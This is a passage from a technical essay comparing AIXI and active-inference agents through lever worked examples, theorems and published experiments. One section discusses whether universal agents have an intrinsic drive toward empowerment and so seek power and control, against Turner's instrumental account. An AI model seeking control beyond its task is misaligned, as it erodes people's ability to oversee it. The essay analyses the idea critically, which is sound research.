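If the agents agree on all four, the match is exact, apart from ties. Some matches hold only in a limit, for example as an agent's preferences become extremely sharp, and then it matters how close an agent with ordinary settings comes to matching. Others are changes of notation that would work for any agent. One way to detect these is to apply the same argument to an agent that always pulls C, the lever that never pays. If that agent also counts as optimal, the argument can't be used to explain why another agent acts well.

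One problem on which the agents act differently is enough to refute exact equivalence. Agreement on one problem is only weak evidence for it, because agents with different objectives often choose the same action. Minimising an upper bound on a loss can also lead to a different action than minimising the loss itself. If two actions have losses of 1 and 2, but the upper bounds on those losses are 3 and 2.5, an agent that minimises the bound takes the second action, although its loss is larger.

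The history-as-state translation by Biehl and colleagues passes the first comparison exactly, provided both agents use the same prior and exact inference. It does not settle the other three.

### Turning rewards into preferences and back

Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, turn a reward $R(s)$ for each state into a preference distribution:

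$$C_\beta(s)=\frac{e^{\beta R(s)}}{\sum_{s'}e^{\beta R(s')}}.$$

The number $\beta$ determines how sharply the agent prefers high rewards. Rewards can be converted to preferences in this way whenever they are finite and the set of outcomes is finite. With $\beta=1$, the five lever percepts get preferences of about 0.36 for "win", 0.24 for "steady" and 0.13 for each of the others.

In the other direction, the logarithm of a preference can serve as a reward, but only if the preference is positive, since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Some uses of a preference distribution have no counterpart in rewards for single percepts. Suppose the agent knows it is in environment 1 and wants its percepts to be "steady" and "win" half the time each. If it scores its random choice as a whole, it does best to toss a coin between A and B. No reward for single percepts can make the coin toss strictly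 better than both levers, because the expected reward of the coin toss is the average of theirs.

The conversion also depends on whether the designer attaches the preferences to percepts or to hidden states. Let the hidden state consist of the environment's number and the last lever pulled. With equal weights on the environments and one pull left, the negative expected free energy of each lever, in nats and without the constant that all levers share, is:

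| Lever | Preferences on percepts | Preferences on states |
|---|---|---|
| A | $0.6\beta$ | $0.6\beta+0.69$ |
| B | $0.5\beta+0.69$ | $0.5\beta+0.69$ |
| C | 0 | 0 |

Higher values are better. The agent pulls A for every positive $\beta$ when its preferences are on states, as a reward maximiser would. When they are on percepts, it pulls B unless $\beta$ exceeds about 6.9. The 0.69 nats are the one bit of information that B gives about the environment. Lever A also gets 0.69 nats in the second column because "steady" corresponds to two preferred states there, one for each environment, and the agent's uncertainty between them raises A's value.

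Rewards can be rewritten exactly as log preferences, but this does not make the two agents equivalent, because expected free energy adds terms that depend on the agent's beliefs. At moderate values of $\beta$, these terms can determine which action the agent chooses.

### When active inference maximises reward

Da Costa and colleagues remove the influence of these extra terms by letting $\beta$ grow without limit. The factor multiplying expected reward then keeps growing, while the entropy and ambiguity terms stay bounded. They prove that, in this limit, the action sequences with the lowest expected free energy also have the highest expected reward. The result covers problems with hidden states, provided that the agent knows how states change and computes its posterior exactly.

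The agent has to find its best action for each $\beta$ before $\beta$ goes to infinity. The limiting preferences put all the probability on "win", but every lever can show something else. If the designer used those preferences directly, all three levers would have an infinitely bad score and the agent could not rank them.

No single value of $\beta$ is large enough for all problems, either. With preferences on percepts, the threshold in the lever example is $0.69/0.1$, where 0.1 is the difference in expected reward between A and B. If A's expected reward were 0.51 instead of 0.6, the agent would need a $\beta$ above 69 to choose it.

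These results concern the best fixed sequence of actions, which may do worse than the best policy. Da Costa and colleagues therefore compare two planners. The standard scheme gives every sequence a weight of $e^{-G}$, where $G$ is its expected free energy, and takes the action whose sequences have the greatest total weight. Da Costa and colleagues prove that in the limit this maximises reward for a horizon of one step, but not in general for longer ones. The recursive scheme (sophisticated inference) scores an action by assuming that the agent will choose the best action again after each later percept. In the limit, this becomes backward induction, which AIXI's formula expresses with its maxima and sums, and it maximises reward for any finite horizon.

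Their argument for the failure of the standard scheme is that it differs from backward induction. The levers provide a concrete case:

| Planner, as $\beta$ grows | One pull left | Two pulls left |
|---|---|---|
| Standard scheme | A | A |
| Recursive scheme | A | B |
| AIXI's rule in the same mixture | A | B |

With two pulls left, the best fixed sequence is to pull A twice, which earns 0.1 less on average than pulling B and choosing the second pull based on the result. The standard scheme can still be optimal over longer horizons if the agent knows the current state and the result of every action is predictable with certainty, because the agent then learns nothing along the way that could change its choices.

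Da Costa and colleagues expect the recursive scheme to "vastly outperform" the standard one in most reward tasks. Their theorems show that it can do better but don't establish by how much, and the loss in this example is only 0.1. They caution that the published version of sophisticated inference generally approximates its beliefs, so its rewards depend on how accurate the approximation is.

The assumption that the agent knows how states change is less restrictive than it seems. In the lever problem, the unknown environment number can be part of the hidden state, and the rules for state changes are then fully known. The same device gives a result about AIXI, which Da Costa and colleagues do not discuss:

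1. Give AIXI a finite lifetime and finitely many possible percepts, and let the state be the history so far. There are then finitely many states.
2. Let the mixture $\xi$ determine how an action extends the history. If it leaves some probability missing, assign that probability to a final state with reward 0.
3. Let the reward of a state be the latest reward in the history, and turn these rewards into preferences with $C_\beta$.
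4. Apply the theorem on the recursive scheme. As $\beta$ grows, the scheme chooses only actions that AIXI's rule also ranks as best.

AIXI with a finite lifetime is therefore a limiting case of recursive active inference. Steps 1 and 2 make the beliefs identical, the recursive scheme provides the same planner and action rule, and the limit makes the objectives agree. For a given lifetime, some finite $\beta$ is enough for both to choose the same actions, but the value needed depends on the smallest difference between a best and a second-best action, which a designer would not know in advance. The agent would also need $\xi$ itself, which no program can compute.

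Even in the limit, the two formalisms differ when several actions have the same expected reward. AIXI's rule allows any of them, while active inference breaks the tie. An active inference agent that observes the state directly chooses the tied action that leads to the greatest variety of future states. Da Costa and colleagues describe this as keeping options open, but the agent may have no control over which of those states occurs. For example, if lever C gave a reward of 0.6 and the state were the displayed word, an agent with one pull left in environment 2 would prefer C to A because of the coin flip, which it cannot influence.

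### One divergence for many agents

Hafner, Ortega and colleagues (2020), in *Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization*, propose a single formula for a much wider range of agents. Let $x$ be everything the agent perceives and $z$ its other variables, such as beliefs, model parameters and actions. The agent adjusts whatever it controls, written $\phi$, to bring the actual distribution $p_\phi$ as close as possible to a target distribution $\tau$:

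$$\min_\phi\;\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\phi(x,z)\,\|\,\tau(x,z)\big).$$

Different variables and targets lead to different familiar objectives. The last column of the table below gives the preferred action for one pull of the original levers, with equal weights on the environments and $\beta=1$. In the last two rows, the preferred action is based only on the named term of the divergence.

| Target | Resulting objective | Preferred action |
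|---|---|---|
| Exponentiated reward | reward plus variety of percepts | B |
| Exponentiated reward times the agent's own percept probabilities | expected reward | A |
| A predictor that infers actions from percepts | empowerment | each lever with probability 1/3 |
| A model of the percepts with unknown parameters | information gain | B |

The same formula describes all the agents, but they still choose different actions. Even the agents in the first two rows, which use the same rewards, choose different levers. The formula reduces to plain expected reward only if the target includes the percept probabilities that the agent itself produces, which cancels the preference for variety. The target then changes whenever the agent's policy changes, so it is no longer a fixed description of the agent's preferences.

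Hafner and colleagues acknowledge that the formula can describe any converged system, because the target can be the distribution that the system already produces. For example, the agent that always pulls C produces "heads" half the time and "tails" half the time. If the target is that same distribution, the divergence is zero and the agent is optimal.

Restricting the targets makes the framework more specific. Hafner and colleagues recommend that any agent with an internal representation also seek information about that representation, so that the agent optimises the same objective for past and future percepts. A designer could reject this advice, and experiments could test it, but their paper is conceptual and reports no experiments.

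They also distinguish two kinds of empowerment. Potential empowerment measures how much influence the agent could have, and realised empowerment measures how much information its actual choices carry into its percepts. Their formula gives realised empowerment. An agent that always pulls A has a potential empowerment of 1.58 bits with the original levers, but its realised empowerment is 0 because its actions never vary.

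Different objectives can also have the same name. Hafner and colleagues write that their divergence equals expected free energy minus the entropy of the percepts. But their expected free energy uses the belief held after the percept, so it has the form that Millidge and colleagues call the free energy of the future. Under the 2015 definition, with exact beliefs, expected free energy differs from the divergence only by the ambiguity. For lever B, the entropy of the percepts is 1 bit and the ambiguity is 0.

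Other results are inequalities. Several probabilistic versions of reinforcement learning minimise the divergence between predicted and preferred percepts, and Tschantz and colleagues show that their free energy of the expected future is an upper bound on this divergence. *Understanding the Origin of Information-Seeking Exploration in Probabilistic Objectives for Control* (2021) derives the same kind of bound for the formula of Hafner and colleagues and calls it a reasonable proxy. The gap in that bound measures how far the agent's beliefs after each percept are from those of the target model. If the gap differs between actions, minimising the bound may lead to a different action than minimising the original objective.

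### The argument that AIXI maximises empowerment

Hayashi and Takahashi make the most ambitious claim. In February 2025 they argued that AIXI's decision rule is mathematically equivalent to minimising expected variational free energy, and that universal agents maximise a form of empowerment. They start from Self-AIXI, which predicts its own actions with a mixture of policies $\zeta$ and then improves on them one step at a time. At its strongest, the argument runs as follows:

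1. Turn AIXI's action values into probabilities with a softmax. The most probable action is then the one with the highest value, so maximising value is a problem of probabilistic inference.
2. Variational empowerment estimates the information between a sequence of actions and the history that follows. Because it relies on an approximate distribution, it falls short of the true information by a gap. With suitable substitutions, this gap is the divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\zeta)$ between the optimal policy and the agent's prediction of its own actions.
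3. The same two terms appear in a free energy for the agent's future, together with a term for prediction error. An agent that lowers this free energy therefore predicts better and becomes more empowered.
4. Self-AIXI learns to act like AIXI, so the gap goes to zero. Variational empowerment then reaches its maximum, and AIXI is an agent that maximises empowerment as well as reward.

If this were correct, the agent would not need a separate drive to explore or to gain control, since both would come from learning to act well. It would also be a new reason to expect advanced agents to seek power, even when power brings no immediate reward.

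### Checking the softmax and the free energy

The first step is correct but has no consequences for behaviour. The exponential function is increasing, so a softmax gives the highest probability to the highest-valued action in any list, including one that ranks C highest. With one pull left, the lever values of 0.6, 0.5 and 0 become probabilities of 0.41, 0.37 and 0.22. An agent that takes the most probable action pulls A, as before, while an agent that samples from these probabilities pulls A only 41 per cent of the time.

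Hayashi and Takahashi then define AIXI's objective as the average of $-\ln p(a)$ under the softmax itself. This is the entropy of the softmax, which is 1.07 nats here. It would be the same if A and C swapped values, so it cannot be used to identify the best action.

The free energy in the third step is the divergence between two distributions over actions $z$ and later histories $h'$. The true one is $p$, and $q$ is the agent's approximation. Hayashi and Takahashi expand it, with an approximation sign, into

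$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\ln q(h'\mid z)\big]-\mathbb{E}\!\left[\ln\frac{q(z\mid h')}{p(z)}\right].$$

To check this, suppose the agent's approximation is perfect, so that $q=p$ and the divergence is 0. The expansion, however, gives the randomness of $h'$ once the actions are known, minus the information between $z$ and $h'$. For an agent that knows it is in environment 1 and pulls each original lever equally often, this is $0.33-1.58=-1.25$ bits, but a divergence cannot be negative. The expansion counts the relation between actions and results twice, once in each direction, and this double counting produces the reward for information.

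This free energy also contains no preferences or rewards, so it is not the expected free energy that active-inference agents use to choose actions. The lever example shows that the claim of exact equivalence is false. With one pull left and preferences on percepts at $\beta=1$, the active-inference agent pulls B for the information, while AIXI's rule pulls A. The limiting result that follows from the theorem of Da Costa and colleagues does hold, but it depends on making the drive for information negligible.

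### A smaller gap does not give the agent more control

Hayashi and Takahashi define empowerment, as usual, with a maximum over all distributions of actions, but then replace the maximizing distribution with the optimal policy. The result measures only the information carried by actions under that policy. An agent that knows it is in environment 1 pulls B every time. Its actions are certain in advance, so they carry no information, although its empowerment by the original definition is 1.58 bits.

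A second substitution changes what the formula measures. Variational empowerment uses a reverse predictor that infers the actions from their results. Hayashi and Takahashi replace it with the policy's own action probabilities, which depend only on what happened before each action. For a single action, this makes the two probabilities in the formula identical, so the information is always 0. For longer sequences, the formula measures how much the agent's actions depend on its percepts. If the agent pulls B and then chooses its second action based on whether the display shows "win" or "lose", it scores 1 bit.

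Even with a correct reverse predictor, closing the gap would not make the agent more empowered. Variational empowerment would be

$$\text{variational empowerment}=\text{information}-\text{gap}.$$

Better prediction makes the estimate exact, but it doesn't change the information in the agent's current situation. To increase that information, the agent would have to move to a situation where its actions have more distinguishable results.

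The extra lever D, which gives a reward of 1 forever but stops the display from changing, is a counterexample to the general claim. An agent that knows what D does and maximises reward pulls it immediately. This is optimal, but it reduces the agent's empowerment from 2 bits to 0, leaving it with no control over its percepts. As the agent learns to predict its own choices, the gap shrinks to zero and variational empowerment reaches its highest remaining value, which is also 0.

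Lever D also shows that the convergence result, which concerns value, does not by itself guarantee that the policies choose the same actions. After D is pulled, every lever gives a reward of 1. If the chosen optimal policy then always pulls A and Self-AIXI always pulls C, their values are equal, but the divergence between the policies need not go to zero.

The premise that Self-AIXI approaches AIXI has further problems. The published proof relies on assumptions that Wyeth criticised in 2025 as unjustified, and Kim and Lee's repair makes the agent act at random with a small fixed probability. With three levers and a probability of 0.005, an agent that otherwise acts optimally and predicts itself perfectly still differs from a deterministic optimal policy by about 0.003 nats.

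Approaching AIXI would not guarantee good exploration either. Hayashi and Takahashi state that AIXI eventually behaves optimally if its prior gives the true environment some weight. But a bad prior can prevent this, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* also notes. If AIXI's prior leads it to pull A forever, moving the self-model closer to AIXI's policy only makes the agent more certain that it will pull A.

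The penalty that Hayashi and Takahashi add to Self-AIXI can push the agent away from the optimal policy. Their rule subtracts $\lambda\ln(\pi^*/\zeta)$ from each action's value, with $\lambda$ positive in the main text. Suppose that the optimal policy $\pi^*$ gives action A a probability of 0.9 and action B 0.1, while the agent's self-model $\zeta$ gives each 0.5. The rule then lowers A's score by $0.59\lambda$ and raises B's by $1.61\lambda$. One passage in the appendix makes $\lambda$ negative, which would correct the direction. But the agent would still need to know the optimal policy to calculate the penalty, and if it knew that policy, it could follow it without the penalty.

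### What remains of the account of power-seeking

Hayashi and Takahashi contrast their account with work by Turner and co-workers, in which agents seek power because it helps them obtain reward later. They describe an agent choosing between two regions that offer the same short-term reward, one with many possible actions and one with few. They argue that an agent that maximizes only reward might be indifferent, while an agent that seeks empowerment prefers the region with more actions.

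This is correct for an agent whose designer has made empowerment part of its objective, because such an agent seeks control for its own sake even if its task looks harmless. The warning about agents with apparently benign aims, such as a scientific system driven by curiosity, is therefore reasonable when the objective rewards control. Curiosity alone doesn't guarantee such a reward, because an agent that seeks information loses interest in an action once it knows the result, however much influence the action gives it.

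The argument does not show that AIXI has an intrinsic drive of this kind. AIXI compares the two regions by total expected reward, not only short-term reward. It prefers the region with more options if those options are likely to lead to higher rewards later, which is the instrumental explanation that Turner and co-workers already give. If the total expected rewards are equal, AIXI's rule allows either choice. If giving up control yields more expected reward, as with lever D, AIXI gives it up.

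## Approximating the agents and running them

AIXI requires a class containing all programs, an exact posterior over that class, and a search through every possible future. To run a similar agent, a designer has to replace at least the class and the search. AIXItl, the computable variant that looks for proofs about programs, is far too slow to use. In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2011), Veness, Ng and colleagues built MC-AIXI-CTW, which they call the first computationally feasible approximation. The table compares their replacements with those in the gridworld experiments of Aslanides and colleagues and the active-inference experiments of Tschantz and colleagues.

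| Part of the ideal agent | MC-AIXI-CTW | Gridworld agents | Active-inference agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All programs | models with a limited memory | mazes of a known type | neural networks that predict the next state |
| Exact posterior | exact, by context tree weighting | exact for a list of mazes, or separate for each tile | several networks trained on different batches of data |
| Search of all futures | Monte Carlo tree search | the same search, usually 6 cycles ahead | repeated sampling of action sequences, 30 steps ahead |

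### Averaging over models with a limited memory

MC-AIXI-CTW encodes each action and percept as a string of bits and predicts the percept one bit at a time. Its models are prediction suffix trees. The most recent bits, taken in reverse order, determine a path through the tree to a leaf, which gives the probability that the next bit is 1. Branches can differ in length, so the prediction may depend on one earlier bit in some situations and on ten in others. The prior weight of a tree is $2^{-c}$, where $c$ is the number of bits needed to describe its branches, so simpler trees get more weight.

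A leaf learns its probability by counting. After $a$ zeros and $b$ ones, it predicts a 1 with probability

$$\frac{b+\tfrac12}{a+b+1}.$$

The number of trees grows extremely fast with their maximum depth. There are 458,330 trees of depth at most 5, and the experiments used depths from 32 to 96. Context tree weighting averages over all of them without listing them. It stores counts at every node $n$ of one large tree and computes

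$$P_n=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KT}_n+\tfrac12\,P_{n0}\,P_{n1}.$$

Here $\mathrm{KT}_n$ is the probability that the counting rule at node $n$ gave to the bits seen there. The term with $\mathrm{KT}_n$ covers the trees that stop at $n$, and the other term covers the trees that continue to its two children. At the maximum depth, $P_n$ equals $\mathrm{KT}_n$. The value at the root is exactly the mixture's probability for the percepts so far. A new bit changes only the nodes on one path, so an update at depth 5 involves six nodes.

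Action bits are part of the context, but the agent doesn't update any counts when it reads them. It therefore treats actions as interventions, as AIXI does.

Suppose the lever agent is in environment 1. It has pulled B four times and seen "win" each time, and pulled C four times and seen two heads and two tails. One bit records the lever and another records the display, with 1 for "win" or "heads". At depth 1, there are only two trees, with equal prior weights. One pools the counts for both levers and predicts a 1 with probability $6.5/9\approx0.72$. The other keeps separate counts for each lever and predicts "win" after B with probability $4.5/5=0.9$. The data have raised the second tree's weight from 0.5 to 0.68, so the mixture predicts "win" after B with probability 0.84.

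Veness and colleagues use a separate context tree for each bit of the percept. They prove that the total expected squared error grows only logarithmically with time if the probabilities of the next percept depend only on a fixed number of recent cycles, this dependence doesn't change over time, and the trees are deep enough. But depth is measured in bits, so a tree of a given depth covers fewer cycles when percepts are larger. In their Pacman task, each cycle takes 26 bits, so a depth of 96 covers fewer than four cycles.

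### Sampling futures instead of searching them all

For planning, Veness and colleagues use ρUCT, a version of the Monte Carlo tree search that had worked well in computer Go. Each simulation has four steps:

1. Start from the present history and follow the search tree, choosing actions by the rule below and drawing percepts from the mixture.
2. On reaching a history that is not yet in the tree, add it.
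3. Continue with random actions until the planning horizon.
4. Add the total reward to the running averages for all histories visited on the way.

In the first step, the search chooses the action with the highest value of

$$\frac{\hat V(ha)}{m(\beta-\alpha)}+C\sqrt{\frac{\log T(h)}{T(ha)}},$$

where $\hat V(ha)$ is the average reward after action $a$, $m$ is the number of cycles left to plan, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the lowest and highest possible rewards. $T$ counts visits, and $C$ determines how much the search favours actions it has rarely tried. The mixture also learns from the imagined percepts during a simulation, so the search can discover that information is useful. The agent then restores the context trees to their earlier state.

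The lever example shows why the search needs a tree. With two pulls left and equal weights on the environments, pulling A and then a random lever is worth about 0.97, compared with 0.87 for starting with B. A planner that uses only random continuations therefore pulls A. ρUCT initially makes the same estimates, but it learns that when its first pull is B, it should pull B again after "win" and A after "lose". Its estimates approach 1.2 for A and 1.3 for B, so it chooses B.

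Given enough simulations, ρUCT's estimates converge to the exact expectimax values. In practice, ρUCT samples a tiny fraction of the possible futures. The 4×4 grid task has four actions, two possible percepts and a horizon of 12 cycles, which gives about 69 billion futures, but 500 simulations were enough for near-optimal performance.

### The scores of MC-AIXI-CTW

Veness and colleagues tested the agent on nine tasks. In the one-dimensional maze and the 4×4 grid, the agent always receives the same observation and must find the goal by remembering its moves and rewards. In the cheese maze, it sees only the surrounding walls. In the tiger task, it can listen before opening one of two doors, and in the extended version it must also stand up at the right moment. The agent also plays tic-tac-toe against a random player, rock-paper-scissors against a slightly predictable one, and three-card Kuhn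 poker against an equilibrium strategy. The ninth task is a partly hidden version of Pacman.

The table gives the resources needed for near-optimal play on eight of the tasks and the resulting average reward per cycle. The last column gives the average reward when random continuations replace the search tree.

| Task | Cycles of experience | Simulations per action | Seconds per action | Average reward | Without a search tree |
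|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional maze | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| 4×4 grid | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
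| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

In some tasks, these scores can be compared with the best possible ones. In Kuhn poker, the maximum is 1/18, or about 0.056. In rock-paper-scissors, the opponent repeats rock after winning with it and otherwise plays at random. The best policy, which averages 0.25, is to play scissors until rock beats it, then paper.

The search tree made a large difference only in the extended tiger task, which requires an intricate series of actions. Veness and colleagues conclude that in most of their tasks, learning an accurate model mattered more than planning several steps ahead. MC-AIXI-CTW also did at least as well as two earlier learning algorithms, U-Tree and Active-LZ, on every task used for the comparison.

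These experiments provide little evidence about how AIXI itself explores, because the agent often chose actions at random while it was learning. The probability of a random action declined over time, but it was still about 61 per cent after 500,000 cycles of tic-tac-toe and 90 per cent after 10,000 cycles of rock-paper-scissors. Veness and colleagues then turned off the random actions and measured the average reward over 5,000 cycles. They needed random exploration because planned exploration would have required a much longer horizon than the agent could feasibly compute. With a horizon of four cycles, for example, the three-lever agent tries B only if environment 1 has a weight above 0.27.

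Pacman was the hardest task, with about $10^{60}$ underlying states and no known optimal score. The agent learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts. It sometimes moved erratically in long corridors with no food or ghosts nearby, perhaps because it could plan only four cycles ahead and remember only about four back. Veness and colleagues also note that it had not learned to chase ghosts after eating a power pill, but they list no reward for catching a ghost, so the agent may have had little reason to chase them.

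### Giving the agent more knowledge

A bounded suffix tree cannot represent every simple rule. If a lever gives a reward only when the agent has pulled A and B equally often, some of the relevant pulls may be further back than the tree can reach. Veness and colleagues propose letting each branch depend on the answer to any yes-or-no question about the history, instead of on one recent bit. If the designer supplies the question "Has the agent pulled A and B equally often?", a tree with a single branch can represent the rule. Context tree weighting still works efficiently with such questions, but the agent can use only those that the designer has thought of.

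Designers can also average two mixtures to cover both classes of environments. With equal weights, this adds at most one bit to the total log loss compared with using either mixture alone.

Another proposed improvement replaces the random continuations in the search with a policy learned from the agent's earlier choices. In a preliminary experiment, this significantly improved performance in the cheese maze. Kim and Lee's AIQI-CTW omits the search altogether.

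### The gridworld experiments

Aslanides and colleagues tested several universal agents in a maze, usually of 10×10 tiles. The agent starts in the top left corner and can move in four directions or stand still. It observes only which neighbouring tiles are walls. The reward is −1 for walking over an empty tile and −10 for hitting a wall. One tile is a dispenser that gives a reward of 100 with probability 0.75 in each cycle. It looks like any other empty tile, so the agent can recognise it only by receiving that reward. The best policy is to find the dispenser and stay there, which gives an average reward of 75 per cycle.

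Unless stated otherwise, the agents started from a uniform prior, used a discount factor of 0.99 per cycle, and planned six cycles ahead with 600 simulations per action. Each result is an average over 50 runs. Aslanides and colleagues present the results as learning curves, without a table of final scores.

The experiments used two classes of models. In the location model, the agent knows everything about the maze except the position of the dispenser, so there are 100 possible environments. Each time a tile gives no reward, the odds that it is the dispenser fall to a quarter of their previous value, while a single reward confirms that it is. In the Dirichlet model, the agent is also uncertain about where the walls are, how many dispensers there are, and how often they give rewards. It stores a separate belief about each tile, which makes updates fast even in large mazes.

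The Bayes agent, which follows AIXI's rule with one of these classes, performed significantly better with the Dirichlet model, where it explored more of the maze because it had more to learn. With the location model, it stayed at the dispenser permanently after the first reward. This is correct if there is only one dispenser, but if there were a second, better one, the agent would never look for it. With either model, the agent had largely stopped exploring by about cycle 150.

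### Knowledge seekers and a noisy dispenser

Aslanides and colleagues measured the knowledge seekers by the share of the maze they explored, not by reward. With the location model, the agent learns where the random dispenser is from the first payment, but later payments remain random, with an entropy of about 0.81 bits per cycle. The square and Shannon agents seek surprising percepts, so they stay at the dispenser for this noise. The relative-entropy agent has nothing left to learn, so it wanders at random and explores slightly more than the others.

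Measuring only reward would not have revealed this failure. The square and Shannon agents earn 75 per cycle at the dispenser, as much as an optimal reward seeker, but for a reason unrelated to reward.

All three agents explored more with the Dirichlet model, the relative-entropy agent considerably more. In one run, it found the dispenser early, ignored the rewards and had explored over 90 per cent of the maze by cycle 440. It then kept revisiting tiles to improve its estimates. Most of the difference between seeking knowledge and seeking noise had not shown up with the narrow location model.

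Another problem is that the planner, ρUCT, requires the highest possible score in a cycle, but the Shannon agent's score has no upper limit. The designer has to choose a limit arbitrarily, and this choice changes how the search balances actions with high estimates against rarely tried ones.

### Thompson sampling with a short horizon

Thompson sampling performed worse than the Bayes agent, although it is asymptotically optimal in mean and the Bayes agent is not. With the location model, it picks a possible dispenser tile, goes there and waits for a whole planning horizon. This makes the search slow, because one or two visits would usually be enough. The Bayes agent keeps moving because unvisited tiles become more likely to contain the dispenser.

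The planner makes this worse because, if the chosen tile is more than six steps away, no simulation reaches the reward and the agent has no reason to move towards it. Even without walls, only 28 of the 100 tiles are within six steps of the starting corner. Thompson sampling takes less computation because it plans with one environment instead of the whole mixture. When Aslanides and colleagues gave both agents 100 milliseconds per action and a horizon of ten cycles, the gap between them narrowed.

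These results are consistent with the optimality theorem, which assumes near-optimal planning over a whole effective horizon. At a discount of 0.99, the first six cycles account for only about 6 per cent of the total weight.

A short horizon also explains an odd result for the Bayes agent, which did worse when the dispenser always gave a reward than when it did so 75 per cent of the time. With a reliable dispenser, the agent can rule out a tile after one unrewarded visit, so it soon eliminates the nearby tiles, and the remaining ones may be beyond the planner's horizon.

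In this deterministic maze, an agent that always acts on the simplest environment not yet ruled out performed significantly better. The experiment treated an environment as simpler the earlier its dispenser's tile came in a list that began near the starting corner, so the agent searched nearby tiles first. This order helps if the dispenser is nearby, but it reflects how the designer numbered the tiles, not program length. The paper also describes BayesExp, the Bayes agent with added bursts of exploration, but reports no results for it.

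### Active inference against reinforcement learning

Tschantz and colleagues tested their free energy of the expected future, which differs from the expected free energy of standard active inference. Their agent observes the state directly, so its information gain concerns only the parameters of its model. It estimates this gain from how much several neural networks differ in their predictions of the next state.

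To choose an action, the agent samples 700 sequences of 30 actions, keeps the best 70, and samples new sequences similar to those. It repeats this seven times and carries out the first action of the best plan. This is open-loop planning, but the objective rewards information directly, so a fixed plan can still include exploration.

The experiments covered five tasks in four simulated environments:

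| Task | Reward | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car: drive an underpowered car up a hill | only at the goal | same agent without information gain; agent that seeks uncertain predictions | optimal in the first episode; the others failed on average |
| Cup Catch: catch a ball in a cup | only at the goal | the same two agents | all similar, after about 20 episodes |
| Half Cheetah: make a two-legged robot run | frequent | soft actor-critic after 100 episodes | substantially better |
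| Half Cheetah: make the robot flip | frequent | soft actor-critic after 100 episodes | substantially better |
| Ant Maze: explore with a four-legged robot | none | random actions | covered substantially more of the maze |

Most results are averages over five runs, and the Ant Maze result is an average over four. As in the gridworld experiments, the results are curves without exact final scores.

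Mountain Car provides the best evidence for the objective, because the agent without information gain is otherwise identical to the agent with it. The car first has to drive away from the goal to build up speed, which random actions seldom achieve. In Cup Catch, random actions do reach the goal, and information gain makes little difference.

The Half Cheetah comparison is less informative. Soft actor-critic learns without a model of the environment, while the active-inference agent learns one and plans with it. Its advantage could therefore come from the model, the planner or the objective. Testing the same agent without information gain would have separated these explanations. In Ant Maze, the agent beats random actions, which shows that it explores, but not that it explores better than other curiosity-driven agents.

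The scale of the preferences also matters. Tschantz and colleagues express them as a bell curve with variance 1, centred on the highest reward. In Mountain Car, where the reward is 0 or 1, reaching the goal improves the score for that step by 0.5 nats. One bit of information is 0.69 nats, so the agent values one bit more highly than a single step at the goal. In a task with larger rewards, the same curve would make information much less important.

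### Telling the causes of failure apart

A poor result can come from the objective, the model class or the planner. The most direct way to find the cause is to change one of them and leave the others fixed.

| What the run shows | Likely cause | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Shannon agent stays at a noisy dispenser | objective | replace its score with information gain |
| Relative-entropy agent wanders after one payment | narrow model class | use the Dirichlet model |
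| Predictions remain poor after long experience | model class | add longer memory or better questions |
| Thompson sampling does not approach a distant tile | planner | lengthen the horizon |
| Tiger agent plays badly with an accurate model | planner | increase the number of simulations |

In a 20×20 maze, the Bayes agent settled at a poor dispenser and never found a better one. Aslanides and colleagues present this as an example of the trade-off between exploration and exploitation, and AIXI can stop exploring when a safe option is good enough. But the short horizon could produce the same result. Suppose the agent earns 50 per cycle and knows for certain that another dispenser, ten steps away, pays 75. With a horizon of six cycles, it stays where it is. With an infinite horizon and a discount of 0.99, moving is worth about 6,770 and staying 5,000. The experiment would therefore need to be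 repeated with a longer horizon before anyone could attribute the failure to AIXI's objective.

Another useful test is to give the agent the true environment and leave the planner unchanged. Aslanides and colleagues include such an agent as a reference for the Bayes agent. If this informed agent also performs poorly, better learning will not solve the problem.

### A comparison on equal terms

None of these experiments tests a universal agent and an active-inference agent on the same task with the same model. The gridworld with 100 possible dispenser locations would suit such a test. Both agents could use exact Bayesian updates, the same closed-loop planner and the same number of simulations, so that only their objectives differ.

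The experiment would have to cover several preference scales. If $\beta$ converts rewards into log preferences, receiving a reward of 100 instead of $-1$ raises the log preference by $101\beta$ nats, while finding the dispenser yields at most $\ln100\approx4.6$ nats of information. At $\beta=1$, reward would almost always determine the agent's choice, but at $\beta=0.01$ the reward difference would contribute only 1.01 nats and information could outweigh it.

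The choice of hidden state would need its own test. If the state records only the agent's position and the dispenser's location, the agent gains no information from further payments once it has found the dispenser. If the state also records each random payment, expected free energy includes an information gain of about 0.56 nats for every cycle at the dispenser. Adding a tile that shows random symbols but never pays would test whether counting this information makes the active-inference agent seek noise.
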